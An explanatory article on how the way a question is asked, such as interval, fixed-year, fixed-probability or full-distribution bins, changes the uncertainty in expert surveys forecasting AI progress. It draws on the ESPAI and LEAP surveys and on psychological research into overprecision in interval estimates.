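# How the way a question is asked changes the uncertainty in expert AI forecasts

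## What are the ways to ask an expert for an uncertain forecast?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes an October 2023 survey in which the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the researchers received one form of the question, and the rest received another. One group's answers implied a 50% chance of this within 34 years, and the other's implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

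The survey was the third round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), after rounds in 2016 and 2022, and it calls the event high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question. With random groups of that size, chance is unlikely to explain a factor-of-two difference, so most of it probably came from the form of the question. This form is called the elicitation format, which is how a surveyor asks for an uncertain quantity, as distinct from what the quantity is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring (the pull of a number a person has just seen).

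### A belief drawn as a curve

An expert who does not know when something will happen can still think some dates are more likely than others. A subjective probability distribution describes this belief in full by dividing 100% of the probability among all possible answers, including "never". Adding up the probability from today onwards gives the cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off at the probability the expert gives to the event ever happening.

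A percentile is a point on the same curve, found by starting with a probability and reading off the date. The 10th percentile is the date by which the expert sees a 10% chance of the event happening, and the 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which the chance is 50%. The 25th and 75th percentiles are the quartiles.

One of the 39 narrower tasks in ESPAI makes a convenient example: installing the electrical wiring in a new home, from a one-sentence instruction and with no further human help. Suppose an expert's median for this is 12 years from now, with a 10th percentile of 4 years and a 90th of 36. Suppose also that the belief is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. This is a natural shape for a waiting time, which cannot be negative but can run on for a very long while. The probability that the task is feasible within *t* years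 is then

P(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − ln 12) / 0.857),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. The 0.857 comes from the stated range: 36 is three times 12, the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, and ln 3 / 1.28 is about 0.857. The formula puts the quartiles at about 6.7 and 21.4 years. It gives probabilities of about 42% within 10 years, 72% within 20 and 95% within 50.

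### Four formats, one expert

A surveyor who wants to learn this curve has four main ways to go about it.

| Format | Question about the wiring task | This expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Between which two dates are you 90% sure it will become feasible? | 3 to 49 years from now |
| Fixed-probability | In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 4, 12 and 36 years |
| Fixed-year | How likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 42%, 72% and 95% |
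| Full-distribution | Divide 100% among 0–5, 5–10, 10–20 and 20–50 years, and later or never | 15%, 26%, 31%, 23% and 5% |

In the interval format, the expert gives a low and a high value that should contain the true value with a stated probability. This is quick, but many different ranges contain 90% of the same probability curve. The answer in the table leaves 5% on each side. "Between now and 36 years from now" is also a correct 90% range for this expert, but it leaves the whole 10% at the late end. A careful surveyor therefore tells the expert how to split the remaining probability.

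In the fixed-probability, or quantile, format, the surveyor sets the probabilities and the expert supplies the matching dates or amounts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the ESPAI paper, gives a version that asks how many years it will be until there is a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of an event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, usually uses 25%, 50% and 75% instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a question about amounts, which asks for the best score any AI model will reach by given dates on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

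In the fixed-year format, the surveyor sets the dates and the expert supplies the probabilities. ESPAI respondents in this group gave the chance of each task becoming feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, except that for HLMI the last date was 40 years. The 40-year date was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. On a plot with years on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, the raw fixed-probability answers fall on three horizontal lines and the raw fixed-year answers fall on three vertical ones.

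Statisticians have their own names for these two formats, and both are easy to confuse with the interval format in the table, which is a different format. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for turning expert knowledge into distributions, uses "variable interval method" for questions that ask for quantiles and "fixed interval method" for questions that ask for probabilities.

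In the full-distribution format, the expert divides 100% among bins that cover every possible outcome. In one version, the histogram method, the analyst first asks for a minimum and a maximum, then cuts the range into equal bins. In the roulette method, the expert places chips in the bins, and each bin's share of the chips is its probability. With SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), the analyst uses the expert's answers to compute an interval at any confidence level. Bins can also represent outcomes other than dates. In the spring of 2026, LEAP panelists divided their probability among levels of impact that AI might reach by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts put an average of 35% on a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 24% on the level above it.

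Surveyors can also combine formats, in which case the reader has to combine the answers. The same LEAP round asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then for the year this will happen, assuming it does. The median probability was 80%. The median answers for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065 at the 25%, 50% and 75% points. An expert who held exactly these views would see only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach an even chance some years later. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

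All the answers in the table come from one curve. An expert with perfectly consistent beliefs would describe that curve whichever question they were asked, so random groups of such experts would differ only by chance. Any systematic difference between the groups would have to come from how the question was asked. Real experts seldom have a complete curve in mind, and they work out much of the answer on the spot. Mikkola and colleagues repeat a standard warning from this literature that two tasks can be mathematically equivalent without being psychologically equivalent.

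Three points do not define a whole curve, so the analyst has to fill in the rest, and the formats leave different parts to fill. The wiring expert's first fixed-year answer is 42% at ten years, so the analyst's formula determines how that 42% is spread over the first ten years. The fixed-probability answers include a point in that period, at 4 years, but none beyond 36 years. Some of the gap between two published curves can therefore come from how the analyst filled them in, rather than from the experts' answers.

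### Three things called "spread"

With many respondents, "spread" can mean three things. Within-expert uncertainty is the width of one person's own distribution, such as the 4 to 36 years above. Between-expert disagreement is how far apart different people's central forecasts are. The pooled distribution is the average of everyone's distributions, and its width reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement.

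Suppose a colleague of the wiring expert gives dates that are all three times as late, with a median of 36 years and a 10th to 90th percentile range of 12 to 108 years. Averaging the two cumulative curves produces a pooled median of about 21 years and a range of roughly 6 to 78 years. The late end of the pooled range is about fourteen times as far away as the early end, compared with nine times in each expert's own range, even though neither expert has become less certain. A change in question format that moved some experts' forecasts later and left others' unchanged would widen a pooled distribution in the same way.

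LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, and the results include all three quantities. The median forecast was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave central forecasts of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more, which shows how much they disagreed. The median answer was 9% for the 25th percentile and 28% for the 75th, which roughly shows how much uncertainty a typical expert expressed. These two ranges are nearly identical, so a reader who saw only "9% to 30%" could not tell whether the experts were unsure or were each fairly sure of something different. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

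Murphy and colleagues then use a standard identity to split the pooled variance into the average of the experts' own variances (doubt) and the variance of their means (disagreement). For this question, doubt made up 53% of the total and disagreement 47%. These figures depend on the curve fitted to each expert's three answers, especially its tails.

Plots of ESPAI results also carry a shaded band around the average curve. This band is a bootstrap confidence interval, not one of the three. To compute it, the analyst draws a new set of respondents at random from the real set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average curve. After doing this many times, the analyst shades the region that holds 95% of the recomputed averages. The band shows how much the average might have moved if other researchers from the same population had replied. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves its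 width, whatever they believe.

Suppose half of a large panel holds the wiring expert's curve and half holds the colleague's. For a date 20 years out, half the panel says 72% and half says 25%, so the average is 49%. With 1,714 respondents, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, the confidence band around that average would extend only about one point either side, although nobody's forecast is within 20 points of it. With the 461 respondents of 2022, the band would be about twice as wide. Grace and colleagues caution that the 2023 band in their own plot is thinner because the sample grew, not because the forecasts converged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) redraws the results to show the spread of individual experts' forecasts. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the entire plot, so the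 paper shows the middle 50%.

### Width in years and width as a ratio

Even for a single expert, whether one range is wider than another can depend on whether width means the difference between the early and late ends or the ratio of late to early. The range of 4 to 36 years has a difference of 32 years and a ratio of 9. If another question format led the same expert to double every date, to 8, 24 and 72 years, the difference would double to 64 years but the ratio would still be 9. A range of 14 to 46 years also has a difference of 32 years, but its ratio is only 3.3.

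When uncertainty is measured in years, a later forecast tends to look more uncertain even if the expert's relative doubt is the same. This matters here because one ESPAI format puts the central HLMI date twice as far away as the other. Dividing the time to the later quartile by the time to the earlier one separates lateness from doubt, so this ratio is the better measure for comparing formats, though someone who has to plan for the event may care more about the years. The LEAP quartiles for AGI are 13 and 39 years from 2026, which gives a width of 26 years and a ratio of 3. The wiring expert's quartiles are only 15 years apart, but their ratio is nearly the same, at 3.2.

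The ratio only makes sense for time counted from the survey date, since dividing one calendar year by another is meaningless. It is also very sensitive to small changes when the early date is close to the survey. Moving that date from two years away to one doubles the ratio but adds only one year to the width. The split between doubt and disagreement also depends on whether time is measured in years or in logarithms. For the wiring expert and the colleague, doubt accounts for about 84% of the pooled variance in years and about 71% in logarithms.

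### When a range is too narrow

The width of an expert's ranges does not show by itself whether the expert has the right amount of doubt. Overprecision means being surer of an estimate than its accuracy warrants. Its usual sign is a low hit rate, where the hit rate is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If someone gives a hundred 90% ranges and only sixty contain the true value, the hit rate is 60% and the ranges were too narrow. A single miss is weak evidence of overprecision, because about one in ten 90% ranges should miss.

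A format that produces wider ranges is not necessarily better. A range of zero to a thousand years for the wiring task would almost certainly contain the truth, but it would be useless. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth every time over a long run of questions, they are too wide. A forecaster can also achieve a hit rate of exactly 90% without conveying any useful information, by giving absurdly wide ranges on nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth.

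Scoring rules deal with this by paying an expert according to the stated probability and the outcome. In the logarithmic version that Mikkola and colleagues describe, an expert who states probability *q* receives log *q* if the event happens and log(1 − *q*) if it does not. If the expert's real belief is *p*, the expected payment is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. An expert who shades the answer towards 50% to look modest, or who exaggerates, therefore earns less on average. Like a hit rate, though, a score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and HLMI forecasts do not have an outcome yet.

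## Why are the ranges people give usually too narrow?

Psychologists have studied overprecision since the 1960s, mostly by asking people about facts they probably don't know but the researcher can look up, such as a country's population or the year of an invention. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true answer, the ranges usually contain it only 30% to 60% of the time.

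### How far the ranges fall short

The classic figures come from *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), in which Alpert and Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, for several percentiles of each unknown quantity, usually including the 1st and the 99th. If the students had judged their own knowledge correctly, only 2% of the true values would have fallen outside those two percentiles. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that 46% fell outside in one group, 39% in another and 21% in the best group. The students' quartiles were also too close together, with only about a third of the true values between them instead of half. A 2025 post on a statistics blog, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that telling people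 to spread their quartiles out isn't enough, because the error varies so much from question to question and from person to person.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked 43 people for 95% ranges for 42 general-knowledge quantities, and 43% of the ranges contained the truth. For each person, they then calculated the single factor by which all their ranges would have to be widened, around the same midpoints, for 95% of them to contain the truth. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become roughly 80 to 380 million at a factor of 5, and would run from below zero to 740 million at a factor of 17.

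The factor of 17 makes the typical answer look worse than it was. If the errors had followed a bell curve, making the ranges about three and a half times as wide would have raised the hit rate from 43% to the 95% target. The rest of the factor comes from a few enormous misses. In 5.5% of the answers, the truth lay more than ten range-widths from the middle of the range, and a 95% target allows only 5% of answers to miss. Most of the ranges that missed needed moderate widening, but a few were extremely far off, so no single multiplier would fix them all.

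### One range or two separate bounds

An expert who gives an 80% range with equal tails should be 90% sure that the truth is above the lower end and 90% sure that it is below the upper end. A surveyor can ask for the whole range at once or for each end separately, and a consistent expert would give the same two numbers either way. In experiments that Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman published in 2004, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once and 57% of the time when they gave each end separately. Splitting the question therefore closed a little under half of the gap between 39% and 80%.

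Asking for each end of a range separately does not always raise the hit rate. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person gave a 90% range and, in separate answers, a 5th and a 95th percentile. They also filled in SPIES, the full-distribution method that the experiment was meant to test. The separate bounds were 33°F apart on average, compared with 24°F for the ranges, yet both forms had a hit rate of 74%. Part of the extra width came from eight people who gave very extreme bounds. One very wide range can add a lot to the average width but at most one hit.

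This experiment is weaker evidence than a sample of 103 people would usually provide, because the actual temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F, so everyone was in effect forecasting one outcome. When the same researchers ran a similar study on temperatures in Washington, DC, with a new and smaller group, the 90% ranges contained the actual temperature only 29% of the time. The difference between 74% and 29% probably reflects how surprising the weather was more than how well each group judged its own uncertainty. Soll and Klayman's result is better evidence of the effect of asking for each bound separately, and Haran and colleagues describe that improvement as modest.

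### Producing a range and judging one

Giving experts a range, instead of asking them to set one, makes a bigger difference. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) gives the example of a customer who wants a banker's view of next year's interest rate. The customer can ask for a range that will probably contain the rate, or name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall within it, and the banker draws on the same belief to answer either question.

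Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found in 1999 that people were far more overconfident when they produced ranges than when they gave probabilities for statements. But the statements were one-sided (for instance, that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants), whereas a range has two sides. In 2003, Hansson and two colleagues therefore had one group judge the same ranges that another group had produced. Twenty students each gave ranges for the populations of 120 randomly drawn countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another twenty students each saw one first-group student's 120 ranges, in random order and without the confidence levels, and gave the probability that each range was correct. As predicted, the producers were much more overconfident than the judges. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), the same three researchers reported two further experiments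 in which the overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

When experts judge how likely a range is to contain the truth, they replace an unrealistic confidence level with a better one, so a supposed 90% range becomes a realistic 50% range of the same width. A surveyor who needs a 90% range can use an adaptive procedure devised by Winman, Hansson and Juslin and described by Haran and colleagues. The surveyor sets the target confidence in advance, say 90%, and picks a starting value, which can be the expert's own estimate, someone else's or a random number. A computer shows a range around that value, and the expert says how likely it is to contain the truth. If the answer is below 90%, the computer shows a wider range, and if it is above 90%, a narrower one. The process stops when the expert's probability matches the target.

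Suppose an expert is estimating a population and the starting value is 50 million. The computer shows a range of 40 to 60 million, and the expert gives a 35% chance that it contains the true value. The computer widens the range to 20 to 80 million, and the answer rises to 75%. At 5 to 95 million the expert says 95%, so the computer tries 10 to 90 million and stops when the expert gives the target of 90%. The expert never has to think of a bound. Ranges reached this way were less overprecise than ranges people produced directly, but when the same people went back to producing ranges unaided, the ranges were as narrow as before. The procedure also takes several questions for each quantity, which is a drawback in a survey that already asks busy researchers about dozens of events.

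Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) found an easier way to combine producing and judging. In their four-step question, the expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high values, without being given a confidence level to aim for. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to a common confidence level. In three small studies, epidemiologists and public health specialists used this method to predict rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists used it to predict populations of marine invertebrates. The ranges rescaled to 80% contained the truth about 68% of the time. This is still too low but much better than the 39% in Soll and Klayman's single-range condition, though the people and questions were different.

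Rescaling an expert's range to a different confidence level can make it too narrow. Suppose an expert gives a low value of 20, a best guess of 30 and a high value of 50, with 60% confidence. The simplest way to get an 80% range is to stretch each side in proportion, by 80/60 or about 1.33, which gives about 17 to 57. But under a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% requires a stretch of about 1.5, so the proportional rule leaves the range somewhat too narrow even if the expert's 60% was exactly right.

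### Small samples from memory

Hansson and colleagues use a naive sampling model to explain the gap between producing and judging ranges. Someone who has to estimate the population of Burma first thinks of a group it belongs to, such as Asian countries, and then recalls the populations of a few members. To produce a range, the person takes percentiles of those numbers. To judge a range, they work out what share of the numbers falls inside it. The model calls this naive because the person treats a few remembered cases as if they were the whole group, and neither step involves wishful thinking.

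When judging, this does little harm, because the share of a random sample that falls inside a given range is on average the same as the share of the whole group. (There is a small bias because the country in question can never be among the remembered ones.) When producing, it does a great deal of harm. Suppose a person recalls three countries at random and offers the smallest and largest of their populations as a range that is certain to contain the answer. The unknown country is in effect a fourth draw from the same group, and each of the four is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. The unknown country is therefore at one of the two extremes, and outside the range, half of the time. With *n* remembered cases the hit rate of this "certain" range is

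(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1),

which is 60% for four cases and 75% for seven. A person would have to recall nineteen to reach 90%. Hansson and colleagues ran a simulation with the real populations of 188 countries, sampling from the same continent, and also found that samples of three caught about half of the true values.

Narrower ranges have the same problem. The researchers estimate that a 50% range based on four remembered cases from a bell-shaped group has a hit rate of 39% if the sample is centred correctly, because a few cases tend to understate the group's spread. Their average is usually off-centre too, which lowers the hit rate to 34%.

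If this explanation is right, people should do better when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer than when they produce a range themselves, and they do. Asking for the two bounds separately should help only if each question prompts the expert to recall new cases, since otherwise both bounds come from the same few numbers.

### One-sided searching

Another explanation is that people look mostly for evidence that supports their best guess. Haran and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people chose between two answers and stated their confidence. Participants who first had to consider evidence against their choice reported lower confidence. Similarly, someone giving a range could settle on a best guess, recall mostly facts that fit it, and then see little reason to include distant values. Asking separately about the upper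 and lower bounds encourages people to look for reasons why the number might be high and reasons why it might be low. This explanation fits Soll and Klayman's result better than naive sampling does.

A related explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little in each direction. Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss this effect, but their review also includes a result that is hard to reconcile with it. In a 1975 experiment, Selvidge asked some people for the median and quartiles before the 1st and 99th percentiles, and asked others in the reverse order. When people began with the median and quartiles, 8% of the true values fell outside the range between those two percentiles, compared with 16% when they began with the extremes. If anchoring on the best guess made ranges too narrow, starting from it should have made them worse.

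### The wish to be useful

Yaniv and Foster think that people give ranges much as they would in conversation, to a listener who has to act on the answer. In an earlier experiment, they showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them that the correct figure was 159. Only the wider range contained that figure, but 90% of respondents preferred the narrower one. People who expect listeners to have this preference have a reason to give up some accuracy to be more informative. The reward for being informative also comes sooner, because a listener can see at once whether a range is usefully narrow but may have to wait years to learn whether it was correct.

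The effect of the format follows from this. Experts asked for a range are under pressure to narrow it, because a wide range is vague. That pressure should ease when they are instead given a range and asked for the probability that it contains the answer, because "60%" is as definite a reply as "90%". It should also ease when they give one bound at a time, since a low bound of 50 million is no vaguer than a low bound of 60 million.

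Yaniv and Foster's three studies used the same 42 questions with different instructions. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing among scales marked in coarse or fine units, such as centuries, decades or single years. Another gave the 95% ranges described above, and a third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The typical widths did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one had been asked for 95% certainty.

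However, people gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates turned out to be further off, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.82 in the three studies. They had a good sense of which questions they knew least about, but made mistakes in turning that sense into a range with the requested level of confidence.

Asking people how confident they are in their own ranges helps to separate the explanations. Under the sampling model, someone who bases a 90% range on a few remembered cases, and then judges it against those same cases, should be 90% confident in it. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, report five experiments in which people had much less confidence in such ranges than the instructions called for, sometimes 50% or less. The sampling model could account for this if people recall new cases when they judge the range, but so large a drop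 is easier to explain if they never meant their answers as 90% ranges. However, the ranges contained the true answer even less often than people's revised confidence implied. The wish to be useful can't explain this remaining overconfidence, because people were now giving a probability, which they can't make more informative by narrowing it. Small samples or one-sided searching could explain it, so there is probably more than one cause.

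### Does "90%" tell anyone how wide to go?

Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people gave ranges of about the same width under many different instructions, including high and low percentages and verbal descriptions of confidence. The same pattern appears in data from 1969, when Alpert and Raiffa gave four subgroups of students different wordings for the outer limits. Lichtenstein and colleagues list how often the truth fell outside those limits.

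| Outer limits the students gave | Share that should fall outside | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum | not specified | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | not specified | 38% |

Asking people for their 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles instead of their 1st and 99th should have cut the share of true values falling outside their ranges to a tenth, but the share fell only from 46% to 40%.

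A serious objection to the overprecision findings is that if people don't treat "90%" as an instruction about width, a low hit rate for 90% ranges doesn't show that they were 90% sure of those ranges. On this view, participants give an ordinary range because almost nobody in everyday life asks for one so wide that it will hardly ever be wrong. The researcher then scores that range against a standard the participants never adopted. A request for 90% will therefore make people look badly overconfident, and a request for 50% much less so, even though their beliefs are the same. Teigen and Jørgensen did find high overconfidence for 90% ranges, and less for 50% ranges or ranges with no assigned confidence.

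The objection explains much of the shortfall, but not all of it. If people gave a comfortable 50% range whatever the instruction, about half of the true values would fall between their quartiles. But in the group of Alpert and Raiffa's students whose 98% ranges missed 39% of the true values, the quartiles contained only 33% of the true values. The shortfall was 17 points for the 50% range and 37 points for the 98% range. If the 17 points are a fair measure of real overconfidence, a little under half of the 37 points would remain after allowing for misunderstanding. This is only a rough calculation, because real overconfidence may differ between the two levels.

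Clearer instructions haven't solved the problem either. McKenzie and colleagues told participants in advance to expect about four misses in forty questions, but they missed about twenty-four. In a 1974 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, Hession and McCarthy urged students to check that their quartiles captured half of the probability. Most of the students who then adjusted their quartiles made them narrower, and only 25% of the true values fell inside. Alpert and Raiffa showed students their results, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and gave them ten new quantities. The share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 23% in one set of students and from 21% to 9% in another. This was a useful gain, but far more than 2% still fell outside.

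People sometimes do give wider ranges when asked for higher confidence. In the experiment by Hansson and colleagues, students' ranges widened as the requested level rose from 50% to 75% and 100%. Each student worked through all three levels in turn, which may have made the contrast easy to notice. An expert who is asked only for a 90% range has no other level to compare it with.

Whatever the cause, planners who take published 90% ranges at face value will see outcomes fall outside them much more often than the 10% of the time they expect, even if the experts who gave the ranges would readily admit to being only 60% sure.

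### What expertise buys

Most of these participants were students answering questions on subjects they knew little about. To test whether knowledge helps, McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and 43 information technology professionals to give 90% ranges for 20 quantities about the university and 20 about the information technology industry. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other, so differences between the groups in age, education or general caution could not be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

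On questions with percentages for answers, such as the share of students from San Diego, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, which is not a reliable difference. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions about quantities, such as revenues or enrolments, the experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. Their ranges were better centred but no narrower. The researchers suspect that this smaller benefit arose because the industry figures ran into the billions and the students did not make their ranges wide enough for numbers that large.

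An expert's range is therefore usually more informative than a novice's, but an expert's "90%" range is no more likely to contain the truth. Other people expect it to be. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage task to 136 more students and asked them to predict the results. The students thought that about 48% of the novices' ranges would contain the truth, which was close, and about 75% of the experts', which was far too high.

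The professionals in this study knew their industry but didn't estimate such figures for a living. AI researchers are in a similar position when they give dates in a survey. Professionals who regularly make a particular kind of estimate have sometimes done much better. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1982 study of auditors whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the truth 93% of the time. However, the auditors had also received detailed training in probability and could revise their answers, so their auditing experience may not be the reason they did well.

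### Forecasts rather than facts

The experiments by Alpert and Raiffa, Yaniv and Foster, Hansson and colleagues, and McKenzie and colleagues relied mainly on questions about existing facts. People's ranges are usually too narrow in forecasts as well, even though nobody can know the answer yet. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Önkal and colleagues had professionals and amateurs forecast exchange rates one day and one week ahead. The professionals made better point forecasts, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* cites several studies, including work by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, that found overconfidence in forecasts of real quantities as well as in general knowledge.

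People can give ranges that are too narrow even when they have good data. In a 1973 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Brown asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities, including the consumer price index, and gave them a long historical record for each. The truth fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest values in the record as their range.

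The exceptions come mainly from people who repeatedly make the same kind of forecast and soon learn the outcome. Murphy and Winkler asked weather forecasters for percentiles enclosing a 75% range for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, 27% and 21% of the temperatures fell outside the range, close to the correct 25%. When one expert predicted attendance for 175 film showings, only 5% of the outcomes fell beyond values he had called astonishingly high or low, though the range between his quartiles was still too narrow. Feedback can also help people with less experience. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), participants forecast the next values of a series and were overconfident at first, but improved once they saw their results. They seem to have learned how much random variation the series contained, and did not simply give enormous ranges.

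Forecasting further ahead can make the problem worse. In an early experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory for 17 "days" and give ranges for events one, two or three days ahead. The share of outcomes that fell outside the students' 98% ranges was 7% at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three days. The students did not improve over the 17 days. AI researchers who forecast events decades away will get almost no feedback along the way.

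## Does filling in the whole distribution make people less overconfident?

Printing distant values on the form is one way to stop people overlooking them. In SPIES, the full-distribution method that Haran and colleagues introduced in 2010, respondents must consider every bin, though they can assign a bin zero probability. They don't have to name a low or high value, because a program calculates the range afterwards.

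### From bins to a 90% range

Suppose an expert fills in these bins for the arrival of some AI capability.

| 2025–34 | 2035–44 | 2045–54 | 2055–64 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

The program starts with the fullest bin, 2035–44, which holds 40%, and then repeatedly adds the likelier neighbouring bin. Adding 2025–34 brings the total to 65%, and adding 2045–54 brings it to 80%. The next bin, 2055–64, holds 12%, but the program needs only 10 more points to reach 90%, so it takes 10/12 of the ten years, or a little over eight. The expert's 90% range therefore runs from 2025 to about 2063.

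The same answers give an 80% range of 2025 to 2054. The 50% range is 2031 to 2044, which covers all of the 2035–44 bin and the last four years of the bin before it. Both the 50% and 90% ranges depend on the assumption that probability is spread evenly within each bin.

This procedure leaves out the least likely outcomes, wherever they fall. In the example, the missing 10% is all at the late end. A range that left out 5% at each end would start in 2027 and finish somewhere in the "later" bin, which has no end. In their experiments, Haran and colleagues treated an open-ended temperature bin as 10°F wide, the same as an ordinary bin. If "later" also covered only ten years, the range with 5% left out at each end would run from 2027 to late 2068, about three years wider than the SPIES range. Haran and colleagues call their rule conservative because it builds the range from as few bins as possible.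 So if SPIES ranges are wider than the ranges people state, the rule for computing them is unlikely to be the reason.

### Higher hit rates from wider ranges

The Pittsburgh residents who forecast the temperature a month ahead also filled in nine SPIES bins, from "below 40°F" through seven ten-degree bins to "110°F or above". The 90% ranges computed from these bins contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, which is not reliably different from 90%. The hit rate was 74% for both the 90% ranges people stated directly and their separate bounds. The computed ranges averaged 32°F wide, compared with 24°F for the directly stated ranges.

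SPIES's advantage over the separate bounds, which are a form of the fixed-probability format, is harder to explain. The bounds averaged 33°F apart, slightly more than the SPIES ranges, yet they contained the temperature less often. Haran and colleagues think the cap on the end bins explains this. No SPIES range could extend below 30°F or above 119°F, whereas the eight people with very extreme bounds went beyond those limits. The typical SPIES range was therefore probably wider than the typical pair of bounds, even though the averages were similar. If so, the experiment does not show that SPIES ranges contain the temperature more often than separate bounds of the same width.

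In the Washington, DC, experiment, the hit rate was 29% for the 24 people who gave a 90% range and 74% for the 92 others who filled in SPIES bins in one of four layouts. However, the Washington and Pittsburgh experiments both favoured SPIES because the actual temperatures were near the middle of the scale. Washington's were between 31°F and 40°F, and the middle of the scale was 34.5°F in all four layouts. Someone who knew nothing about the weather but favoured the middle of the screen would have scored well.

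Haran and colleagues dealt with this in their largest experiment. They asked 334 people in a Pittsburgh laboratory what year each of 16 twentieth-century American presidents was first elected. The answers were scattered across the century, and everyone knew the limits were 1900 and 1999. Each person gave 90% ranges for eight presidents and filled in ten decade bins for the other eight. The SPIES ranges contained the right year 77% of the time and averaged 36 years wide, while the stated ranges contained it 54% of the time and averaged 18 years.

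SPIES still fell 13 points short of 90% in this experiment, even with ranges twice as wide as the stated ones. If people's errors had followed a bell curve, doubling the width of every stated range around its midpoint would have raised the hit rate from 54% to about 86%. In the Pittsburgh temperature experiment, the same calculation gives a hit rate of 87% for ranges a third wider than the stated ones, almost exactly what SPIES achieved. These figures are rough because real errors include more extreme misses than a bell curve allows. But the midpoints of the SPIES ranges weren't reliably closer to the truth in any of the three experiments, so the extra hits seem to have come from the extra width. An analyst who knew in advance how much to widen everyone's stated range could get a similar result.

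### Does the effect last?

Haran and colleagues also claim that SPIES changes how people think about later questions. In the presidents experiment, ranges averaged 15.6 years wide among people who gave them before seeing any bins, and 20.8 years among people who had already answered questions about eight presidents using SPIES. By contrast, people immediately returned to their usual narrow ranges after using Winman, Hansson and Juslin's adaptive procedure.

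*Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran's doctoral dissertation, reports three more experiments on this carryover. Participants saw a set of numbers and then estimated where the numbers lay. In one experiment, 90% ranges covered about 64% of the numbers for people who had not yet used SPIES and 76% to 79% for people who had. The improvement was just as large when the practice question concerned a different set of numbers. In the next experiment, practice with SPIES helped only when the practice numbers were bunched together. People's ranges then covered 78% of a new set, compared with 57% after practice with ordinary ranges. When the practice numbers were evenly spread, the figures were 64% and 67%.

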